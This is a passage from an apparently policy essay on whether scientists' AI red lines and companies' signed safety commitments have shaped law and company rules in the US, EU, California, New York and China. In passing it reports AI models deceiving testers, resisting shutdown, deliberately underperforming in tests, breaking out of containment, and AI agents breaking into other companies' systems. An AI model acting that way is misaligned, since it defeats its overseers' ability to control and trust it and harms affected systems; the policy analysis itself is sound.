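Some supporters of the government view would go further and exclude companies altogether, because their signatures could compromise the scientists' independence. The Safe AI Forum already keeps some distance from companies by refusing money from AI laboratories. One of its funders is the Packard Foundation, an American charity, whose *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The Venice participants wanted the same separation for research on ways to verify developers' safety claims. They asked a wide range of governments and philanthropists to fund this research so that the results would be independent and credible.

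On this view, a minister deciding whether to believe a developer's safety case needs advice from people whose income doesn't depend on that developer. If companies had co-signed the Beijing red lines, the minister might suspect that they had negotiated for red lines that ruled out only things they never planned to do, and would have no way of finding out whether they had.

By contrast, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a research agenda, with chapters on risk assessment and building reliable systems, rather than a list of things nobody may build. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, has a place on its steering committee, and the contributors took part as individuals. Industry's presence may not be why the document took this form, since the organisers presumably set out to write a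 research agenda. But it does show the kind of document that scientists and industry find easy to work on together.

The independence argument is a good reason to refuse companies' money and keep them out of the drafting, but a company can sign a finished text without having funded or drafted it. Drafting and signing are hard to separate at the dialogues, because the participants write the statement together and then sign it. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI presumably had the same chance as anyone else in the room to influence the wording. A company that endorsed a statement after publication would have no such chance. Z.ai signed the Global Call as an organisation, and it is hard to see how this made Bengio or Russell less independent.

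### Unelected scientists and the American objection

A critic may ask what authority unelected scientists have to decide what anyone can build. The United States government has raised a version of this objection against global AI governance. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the United Nations in September 2025 that his government rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). Five months later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

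In New Delhi, he argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He told other governments not to join efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", and not to give up their capacity to innovate for "the self-satisfaction of technocrats". He also argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competitors and leaves poorer countries behind. The administration had already expressed some of its distrust in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the plan's complaints included "burdensome regulations" and the growing influence of the Chinese Communist Party on international efforts.

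Kratsios did not mention the scientists' dialogues. His example of a bad forum was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which states take part. Someone who denies that an assembly of states has authority over American companies is unlikely to grant it to a few dozen self-selected professors. But in the same speech Kratsios supported a national framework to protect children and workers, along with rules for particular sectors and uses. An American law containing one of the Beijing red lines would be consistent with what he said, but a treaty containing it probably would not.

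American officials have since left some room for cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, described the White House as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was open to working more closely with other countries on some technology and cyber issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The organisers of the *Appel mondial* report that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for AI guardrails at their 2026 summit. They also count Vice President Vance among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's words. Washington seems more willing to accept an agreement between two governments on specific dangers than a list from the UN.

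Scientists usually answer that they advise and governments decide. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* summarises a session at which Bengio and another speaker described a missing layer between scientific evidence and legislation, in which scientists would set out the options without dictating a choice. This describes the Global Call fairly well, since its organisers leave the content of the red lines to diplomats and scientists together. It fits the Beijing statement less well, because the signatories named five things that no AI system should do and offered no alternatives, although governments remain free to ignore the list.

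Another answer is that the companies weren't elected either. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* describes a voluntary American scheme in which federal agencies and developers assess models through a classified process and together choose the "trusted partners" who see them first. The order that created the scheme provides for no hearings or public comment. By comparison, outsiders can fairly easily criticize a published, signed statement. Gabriela Ramos, in *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, finds it troubling that Anthropic appeared more concerned about ethical limits than the American military did. She wants public institutions that can oversee the technology, and does not want companies to write the rules even when their limits are good.

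These answers address the principle better than the practical problem. Before the UN's dialogue in the summer of 2026, its organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups ranked safety first and only governments ranked capacity building first. The scientists' priority is therefore widely shared, at least among those who chose to reply. But governments are the only group with the power to make law, and the United States took part in the dialogue only at working level.

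The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 gives the organisers of the *Appel mondial* a precedent for going ahead without the great powers. A coalition of smaller states and campaigners produced it although the largest military powers refused to join. The precedent is weaker for AI. Dozens of countries made or used landmines, so a treaty among those willing to sign could achieve a lot. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States would not directly bind American developers at home, and would affect them mainly through the foreign markets where they want to sell.

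### The case for enforceable rules

Holders of the enforcement view worry that technology companies alone decide whether their models are safe to release. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, described this situation in *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (May 2024), writing that "Nobody else has a veto." Advisory boards existed, but no American official could stop a release on safety grounds.

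The rest of the argument is mostly about incentives. A company that holds back bears the whole disadvantage itself, while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from a safer world. Each competitor that goes ahead increases that disadvantage. A rule can change this only if it applies to all the competitors and the penalty for breaking it is larger than the gain. Rival countries won't believe that the other side is obeying unless they can check.

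Several groups have proposed ways to check compliance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted an international agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI capability while keeping today's safe applications available. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would restrict the scale of AI training and prohibit or limit dangerous research. The plan relies heavily on verification because the parties don't trust one another.

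AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes whole-lab inspections, which would let the two countries see what research each other's developers were doing and enforce detailed limits on it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government set a maximum level of risk and use independent assessors to enforce it. One example it gives is a rule that each company must incur less than 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit could still run a risk of about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). The project's forecasters call this kind of regime their best guess at the ideal one, but acknowledge that it needs more preparation than simpler limits and may be hard to run competently. Two honest assessors could easily disagree by a factor of ten about so small a probability.

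The obvious objection to the enforcement view is that nobody has built the mechanisms it calls for, and the governments that would have to build them currently resist global rules. AI Frontiers' slowdown article argues that if the race became dangerously unstable, and the United States slowed its own developers and offered China a reciprocal audit, China would have a strong incentive to accept. That may be right, but it depends on a crisis and on an American government willing to move first. Until both conditions are met, the enforcement view explains why companies are unconstrained but offers no way to constrain them.

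### Whether a signature costs anything

Someone who holds the enforcement view might reply that a weak promise can be worse than none. A company gets a favourable headline on the day it signs, while any burden comes later, if at all. In the meantime, a minister who was considering legislation can point to the promise instead. A company that intends to ignore the commitment can sign it as easily as one that means to keep it, so the signature doesn't help outsiders tell them apart.

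Some people inside the industry agree. *Towards guardrails, not guidelines*, a policy essay by the AI company Imbue, dismisses the dominant firms' proposals as either "distracting, like drafting letters of concern" or toothless, and calls for laws and industry norms. Imbue has an interest in the argument because it competes with those firms for attention and money, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

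The best reply is that a public promise gives critics and staff something to hold the company to. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls global compliance with the Seoul commitments "patchy" and says that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. This criticism was possible only because the companies had signed. DeepSeek could not be accused of breaking the Beijing statement, since it had never agreed to it. When a company has made a promise, critics can point to a missing document or a skipped test, which is harder for the company to dismiss than a general complaint about irresponsibility.

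This reply has two weaknesses. A company caught breaking a promise may not be punished for it, and the article mentions no company that lost a customer, employee or contract that way. Staff can also put pressure on a company that has made no promise. In the dispute over Anthropic's military contract, the Google and OpenAI employees who signed the open letter used a rival's limits as their standard, without waiting for their own employers to sign anything.

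Ramos recounts that, in the same dispute, the US defence department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company insisted on its limits. An outsider can learn much more about a company from a limit it keeps despite such consequences than from one it has never had to give anything up to keep. By this measure, outsiders learned little from a company's signature at Seoul on the day itself, and they would learn more only if the company later gave something up to keep its word.

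### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation helps to show where the three views part. Suppose that a company would gain g by crossing a red line, for example by releasing a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks. Outsiders detect the crossing with probability p, and the company then loses r. If it cares only about expected money, it holds back only when

p × r > g.

The table's figures are invented for illustration. The gain, g, starts at $100 million. It rises to $300 million in the last column, where a rival has already crossed the line and is taking customers, making it more expensive to hold back.

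| Arrangement | p | r | p × r | If g is $100m | If g is $300m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned statement | 0.5 | $40m | $20m | Crosses | Crosses |
| Signed promise | 0.5 | $120m | $60m | Crosses | Crosses |
| Fine, ordinary detection | 0.5 | $400m | $200m | Holds back | Crosses |
| Fine, with inspectors | 0.9 | $400m | $360m | Holds back | Holds back |

If the company crosses a red line in an unsigned statement, it risks some bad publicity and perhaps a few resignations. Signing triples the loss, from $20 million to $60 million, because critics can now say that the company broke its word. The company still crosses, but the signature would have stopped it if the gain had been between those two amounts. The promise therefore works only when the temptation is small, and the temptation is likely to be large for a company with a model near a red line.

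The fine stops deterring the company once its rival crosses the red line, even though the law hasn't changed. The company then gains $300 million by crossing too, so a $400 million fine holds it back only if the chance of detection is above 75%. Inspectors can make the fine effective again by raising that chance to 90%.

If the same fine covers both companies and the chance of detection stays at 0.5, each company's expected loss from crossing is $200 million, and there are two possible outcomes. If each expects the other to hold back, crossing would gain it only $100 million, so both hold back. If each expects the other to cross, crossing would gain it $300 million, so both cross. A believable public commitment by each company might settle which outcome they both expect, and so which one happens, but only because the fine is in place. The signature view and the enforcement view are therefore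 less opposed than their holders tend to suppose.

The calculation leaves out several things that matter for red lines. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a fine for helping to cause a pandemic would be far too small, and it would also come too late. This is a reason to demand proof of safety during training and before deployment, as the Oxford scientists did, instead of relying on penalties afterwards. Violations are also much harder to detect when a company uses a dangerous model only internally. And the government can penalize restraint, as the designation of Anthropic shows.

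### Four questions of fact

Nobody knows the real values of g, p and r for any frontier developer. But people who disagree about signatures are in effect disagreeing about those values, and some of the evidence is public. It bears on four questions:

- Have the red lines entered law or companies' own rules? The government view needs at least some of them to have done so, preferably with a traceable link to a statement. If companies adopted similar rules for their own reasons, the overlap proves little about the scientists' influence.
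- Have the companies that signed at Seoul kept their promises? Promises kept at real expense would support the signature view. If companies broke them and lost nothing, the charge that signing is cheap would be hard to resist.
- Do Chinese signatures change the picture? Singer's floor needs developers in both countries. A Chinese promise that American companies believed could also lower the gain they expect from racing ahead, but one they disbelieved would leave that gain where it was.
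- Why have companies held back models, when they have done so? A delay might follow from a promise, a legal duty, a company's own safety rule, staff pressure, an accident or a poor product. Each view predicts a different cause, and a company's stated reason isn't always the real one.

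## Whether the red lines have passed into law and company rules

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The scientists in Beijing agreed on their five red lines in March 2024, too late to shape either document, though both already covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. The scientists may have borrowed from the companies, or both groups may have drawn on the same small community of researchers. METR, an evaluation non-profit, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

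The Seoul summit in May 2024 is a more obvious cause of most of the later frameworks than the Beijing statement. Sixteen companies promised there to publish a framework, and four more joined them afterwards. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. The Beijing statement came two months before Seoul, so the scientists could have influenced what the host governments asked for, but a similar list of dangers doesn't establish that they did.

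### What would show influence

A citation would be better evidence than a resemblance, because it would show that the company or regulator had read the statement. The clearest citation so far is in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its organisers credit Chinese and American scientists for their example of a ban on self-replication, and list the Beijing statement among existing red lines. But both documents are appeals to governments, not laws or company rules. The general passages on thresholds that METR quotes from nine companies' frameworks do not mention IDAIS.

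Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, signed the Global Call, and so did Scott Wiener, the Californian state senator who wrote the AI safety law SB 53. But negotiators had settled the main content of the AI Act by December 2023, and California's legislature passed SB 53 shortly before the Call's launch in September 2025. The signatures therefore show that people who had already written AI laws liked the idea of red lines, but not that red lines shaped those laws.

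The most persuasive sign that a law or company rule drew on a red-line statement would be unusual wording with no earlier source. The Beijing line on deception is a good candidate because it covers systems that mislead their designers or regulators specifically about the other four lines. A company rule with the same structure would be hard to explain unless its author had read the statement. A rule against helping terrorists make nerve gas would be weaker evidence, since it could have come from many other sources.

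### The five lines compared

The table compares each Beijing red line with company frameworks, the main European and Californian rules, and the AI Safety Governance Framework, an official Chinese standard. The company counts come from METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, and some companies have since loosened theirs. "EU Code" is the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act.

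| Beijing red line | Company safety frameworks | EU Code and California's SB 53 | Chinese official framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying or improving itself without human approval | Six of twelve cover automated AI research; few name self-replication. Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards | EU Code: a possible source of loss of control, which developers must assess | Describes self-improvement as a trend that calls for vigilance |
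| No undue power seeking | Seldom by name; a few cover loss of control or misalignment | EU Code: a possible source of loss of control. California: covers models that evade their developer's control | A possible future risk |
| No substantial help with weapons of mass destruction | Eleven of twelve, usually defined by who receives the help | Both: a risk to assess and reduce | A misuse risk |
| No autonomous cyberattacks causing serious harm | Ten of twelve; another covers malware | Both: a risk to assess and reduce | A misuse risk |
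| No consistent deception of designers or regulators | Some, as models that only pretend to share their developer's aims | EU Code: a possible source of loss of control. California: developers must report dangerous cases | A risk of the model itself |

Every red line has a counterpart in law or company rules, though always in a changed form. The Beijing signatories wrote that no AI system should have certain abilities, whereas companies promise to add safeguards when a model acquires them. If OpenAI trained a model that could carry out a devastating cyberattack on its own, the model would cross the Beijing line simply by having that ability. Under OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, the same model would have reached a threshold, and the company could release it after reducing the risk sufficiently, by its own judgement. At the higher "Critical" level, the safeguards must also be in place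 during development.

This change matters less for some models than for others. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and reliably blocks dangerous requests, the public may be about as safe as if the model lacked the ability. This isn't true of an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards after downloading it. Nor is it true if someone steals the weights, which is why eleven of the twelve companies include rules on securing them. Blocking requests also offers little reassurance about self-improvement or deception, where the danger is that the model escapes its developer's control.

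The companies also improved on the scientists' text. The Beijing signatories left "substantially" undefined. Anthropic's framework has one threshold for a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and another for a model that substantially advances a moderately resourced state programme. An evaluator can test a model against either threshold by giving some volunteers access to it and comparing their progress with that of a group without it.

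OpenAI measures its model's help to novices against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Meta asks how far its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival has already released a model that gives the same help, Meta's might no longer count as unique. A threshold that rises with the competition would be a poor red line, because each release would make the next one easier to justify.

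Only eight of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting development, and nine include conditions for halting deployment. Amazon and xAI set conditions only for halting deployment, so they could keep training a model that they would not release. The wording also varies in strength. Meta commits to stopping development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk, while xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

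Power seeking and deception, the two lines covered by the fewest company rules in 2023, have recently attracted more attention. Flynn, King and Dragan announced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025), the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation and began to review cases in which a model might resist human attempts to shut it down. These additions address subjects close to the Beijing lines, but harmful manipulation means changing people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, whereas the Beijing scientists were worried about a system that fools the people testing it.

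The new version appeared on the same day as the Global Call, so the Call can't have prompted it. The Beijing statement was eighteen months old by then and could have prompted it, but by 2025 developers also had their own evidence of models deceiving testers and resisting oversight, which would have been reason enough to write such a rule.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, but none of its bans matches a Beijing red line. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A developer may sell a model with any of the five Beijing capabilities if it manages the resulting risk well enough.

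Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. This power is closer than anything else in force to the shutdown that the Oxford scientists wanted, although the company could presumably still use the model in California.

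Most developers use the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The Code's rules on risk tiers are the closest it comes to a red line. For each serious risk it identifies, a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its current model has not reached. When a model reaches the highest tier, the company must define a higher one, whereas a red line in the scientists' sense would not move. Under the Code, a signatory has to stop only if it finds the risk unacceptable by the criteria it sets out in its own framework.

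Europe also offers the best example of a red-line scientist helping to write a rule. Bengio, who had signed the IDAIS statements, chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. The finished Code covers replication, deception and power seeking, which few companies had addressed by name. But a different working group dealt with identifying risks, and Bengio had been warning about these dangers in his own papers and speeches for some time. He would probably have argued for the same provisions without the dialogues.

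At least one company seems to have taken wording from the EU Code into its own rules. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), which dates from the month after the Code's publication, defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power-seeking behaviour among the possible causes. The Code has the same definition and the same list. This shared wording makes the company's rules traceable to the Code, which is backed by fines, but a link from the Code to the Beijing statement remains a guess.

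### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law lets the company set those thresholds, so it forbids no capability. However, it allows the state's attorney general to enforce promises that a company could previously drop without notice. The company can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

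California's law comes closest to the scientists' list in its definition of catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Developers must also tell the state if a model deceives them to escape monitoring, when this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law therefore requires developers to report such deception after it occurs, whereas the Beijing scientists wanted no system to be capable of it.

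The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which would be trivial for a company with a valuable model to release. The law probably has its main effect through disclosure, because staff, customers and journalists can compare what a company does with what it has published. A proven breach now violates state law as well as embarrassing the company.

Lawmakers in California and New York tried to prohibit dangerous releases. An earlier bill by Wiener, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Bengio, Russell and Hinton publicly supported it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to changes that removed the ban and brought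 the Act closer to California's law. From January 2027, the Act will require large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report incidents.

This history is better evidence about the scientists' influence than any comparison of texts. Three of the best-known signatories asked for a specific law that would have stopped some releases, and they did not get it. The version that survived lets companies write their own rules. For the government view to hold, the scientists would need to have had more success than this in the state where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

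### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

The Chinese government has set out its view of AI risks in a series of documents from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. One of these, the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), appeared six months after the Beijing statement. The AGORA database classifies the statement as addressed mainly to government and the framework as applying mainly to the private sector. Companies don't have to obey the framework, which the law firm Haynes Boone describes as non-binding guidance in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*.

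The first version already warned, in a passage on future loss of control, that AI might replicate itself and seek power. Both subjects are on the Beijing list, which came earlier, and Chinese officials had heard the red lines directly from the scientists in March 2024. This is probably the strongest circumstantial evidence that the red lines influenced an official text anywhere. But Western researchers had written about self-replicating and power-seeking AI for years, and Chinese standards experts read that literature too, so the warnings may have come from there.

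TC260 published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) that the committee kept the original structure, refined the classification of risks and introduced the principle of grading them by severity. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The second concern particularly affects Chinese developers because many of them release their models' weights.

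Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, reports that the government drafted the second version with professional institutions, research organisations and "leading enterprises". If the researchers included signatories of the dialogues, they had a direct opportunity to get the red lines into the text, but the companies had the same opportunity to keep firm limits out.

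The third version, from September 2026, is the most explicit about the subject of the first Beijing line. MIRI quotes TC260's observation that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement. The committee wrote that whether this could escape human control "demands attention and vigilance". It also treated deception and disobedience as risks of the model itself, and covered industry reports of models resisting shutdown, deliberately underperforming in tests and breaking out of containment.

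Over two years, TC260 has moved towards the scientists' description of the danger but hasn't adopted their remedy. It advises developers to watch for self-improvement, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted nobody to build a system capable of it without human approval. Chinese standards can later become binding rules, so the third version may matter more in a few years than it does now.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

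Several people from the dialogues have since gained an official platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It is a network of existing institutions that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the most detailed account of it, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

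They name three especially influential figures: Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, both from the IDAIS dialogues, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council who signed the Global Call. The association's address is at Tsinghua University, where Yao and Xue work. Its members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which both had staff among the IDAIS signatories.

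Singer and colleagues trace the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. In their account, the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk helped these scientists present safety as a legitimate policy issue. This is a rare case of researchers crediting a signed statement with influencing government. However, the statement contained no red lines, and it helped to produce an institution rather than a law or company rule.

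The association has little power over developers. It mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Unlike the British institute, it doesn't appear to be set up to test frontier models itself, although some of its members run their own evaluations. Singer and colleagues found that it imposed no binding safety requirements on Chinese companies and had not yet turned its international work into substantial domestic safety policy. They suspect that the government backed it largely to gain a voice abroad, while economic growth remained its priority at home.

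They are more hopeful about the long run, because a speech by Xi suggested that the group might be influencing the leadership's thinking. That is plausible, because many of its members already advised the government, but this also makes it hard to attribute the influence to the red-line statements. Fu Ying, for example, was a vice foreign minister long before she attended a dialogue, and officials may listen to her for that reason.

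### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of six American companies signed the one-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, while campaigners use the word in a stricter sense. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

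The accord has what the scientists' statements lack. Senior executives signed it, and the text says what their companies will do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
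- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from both.

All of this concerns how a company supervises its models. The accord's one passage that resembles a red line is a request that companies ensure their models do not hack into technical systems in unintended ways. The Beijing line on cyberattacks would rule out the ability itself, whereas under the accord a model may have that ability and presumably use it if the company intended it to.

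The accord is also weak as a promise. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, so each company can choose an evaluator and agree with it on what to test. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, because outside audits and board committees could uncover problems that a company would otherwise overlook or hide. The signatories also agreed to develop common standards, which might later become law.

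Nothing in the reports connects the accord with the scientists. The accord followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, which are the obvious reason for its clause on unintended hacking. It also fits the earlier pattern of American signatures, since it prohibits nothing the executives plan to build.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

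Four days before the accord, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word apart from the name of the technology. The talks are for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and neither announcement mentions a limit on what anyone may build.

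In November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This overlaps with the Beijing scientists' roadmap, in which they asked for better testing methods. If the two governments came to trust similar tests, each could more easily check whether the other's developers were near a dangerous threshold. So far, though, they have not agreed on a procedure for the exchange.

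Trump and Xi went further on military use. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends the two countries' 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. It is a red line on use, and the states accepted it without asking any company to sign. But it binds armed forces, if it binds anyone, and a developer could obey it without changing the models it trains.

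The two presidents still disagreed on civilian AI. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the same gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI.

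### The Global Call's deadline

Trump's position leaves little chance of the international agreement that the Global Call demanded by the end of 2026. Governments had not reached one by late November. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within the next year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That timetable runs to late 2027, which suggests he did not expect an agreement by New Year. He also asked for a framework based on principles, which could be much looser than a list of prohibitions.

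The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also describes more modest ways to meet its deadline of the end of 2026. States could begin a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing governments could issue a joint ministerial statement to launch talks on a binding treaty. Neither appears to have happened yet, although a few weeks remain.

The closest thing to such a statement came on 21 September, when the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders support it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. They want independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds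 are crossed", as worded in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

The leaders used the same concept of capability thresholds as the Venice and London scientists, but they specified no thresholds and opened no negotiations. In the leaders' version, reaching a threshold would lead to a meeting of governments, while in the scientists' version it would lead to a safety case or a delayed release. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

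Support for the idea has grown within the UN. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines in September. Bengio, a founder of the dialogues, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, which gives him a formal position from which to advise governments. The organisers had hoped that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, would produce clear and verifiable red lines. The next session is in May 2027 (dpa-AFX, *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*), five months after the deadline.

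## Whether companies kept the promises they signed at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments come closer to a red line than any other text that companies have signed in their own names. The companies that signed them at Seoul in May 2024 promised that in some circumstances they would not build or release a model. If a company's consent makes a limit effective, as the signature view holds, these companies' later conduct should show the effect.

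### What the companies promised

The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs. The first four deal with the models themselves. In them, each company undertook to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
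- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come;
- describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights;
- state what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, continue only if it judges the remaining risk to be below that level, and otherwise neither develop nor deploy the model.

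In the other four paragraphs, the companies promised to keep improving their methods, assign responsibility for the work, tell the public how they were carrying it out, and explain what part outsiders play in checking it. The only deadline, in the preamble, was for each company to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

The signatories did not agree on any threshold. The law firm Freshfields reads the text as leaving each company to decide which risks it deems intolerable. Companies were supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments, but only "as appropriate". A company could set its cyber threshold at an attack that disables a national power grid, and a model able to break into hospital networks would then fall below it. The main limit on this discretion is a sentence near the end saying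 that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. This rules out thresholds too vague to check, but companies can still set them too high.

Nobody is responsible for enforcing the commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced them, but the text provides for no inspector, penalty or complaints procedure. It also allows the companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs to "evolve", as long as the companies publish the changes and their reasons. Read literally, this would allow a company to withdraw its promise to stop on the same conditions.

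Two founders of the scientists' dialogues welcomed the commitments. In the UK government's press release on the day of the announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Ya-Qin Zhang called them a significant step forward on transparency. Yoshua Bengio praised the companies' promise to halt models that present extreme risks, but added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

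### Who signed and who published

Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Magic, NVIDIA, MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the additions to 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

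METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which of the twenty signatories have published a framework. The table combines its December 2025 list with an earlier edition from around the deadline.

| Framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Published by about the Paris deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (as a draft) |
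| Published late | NVIDIA |
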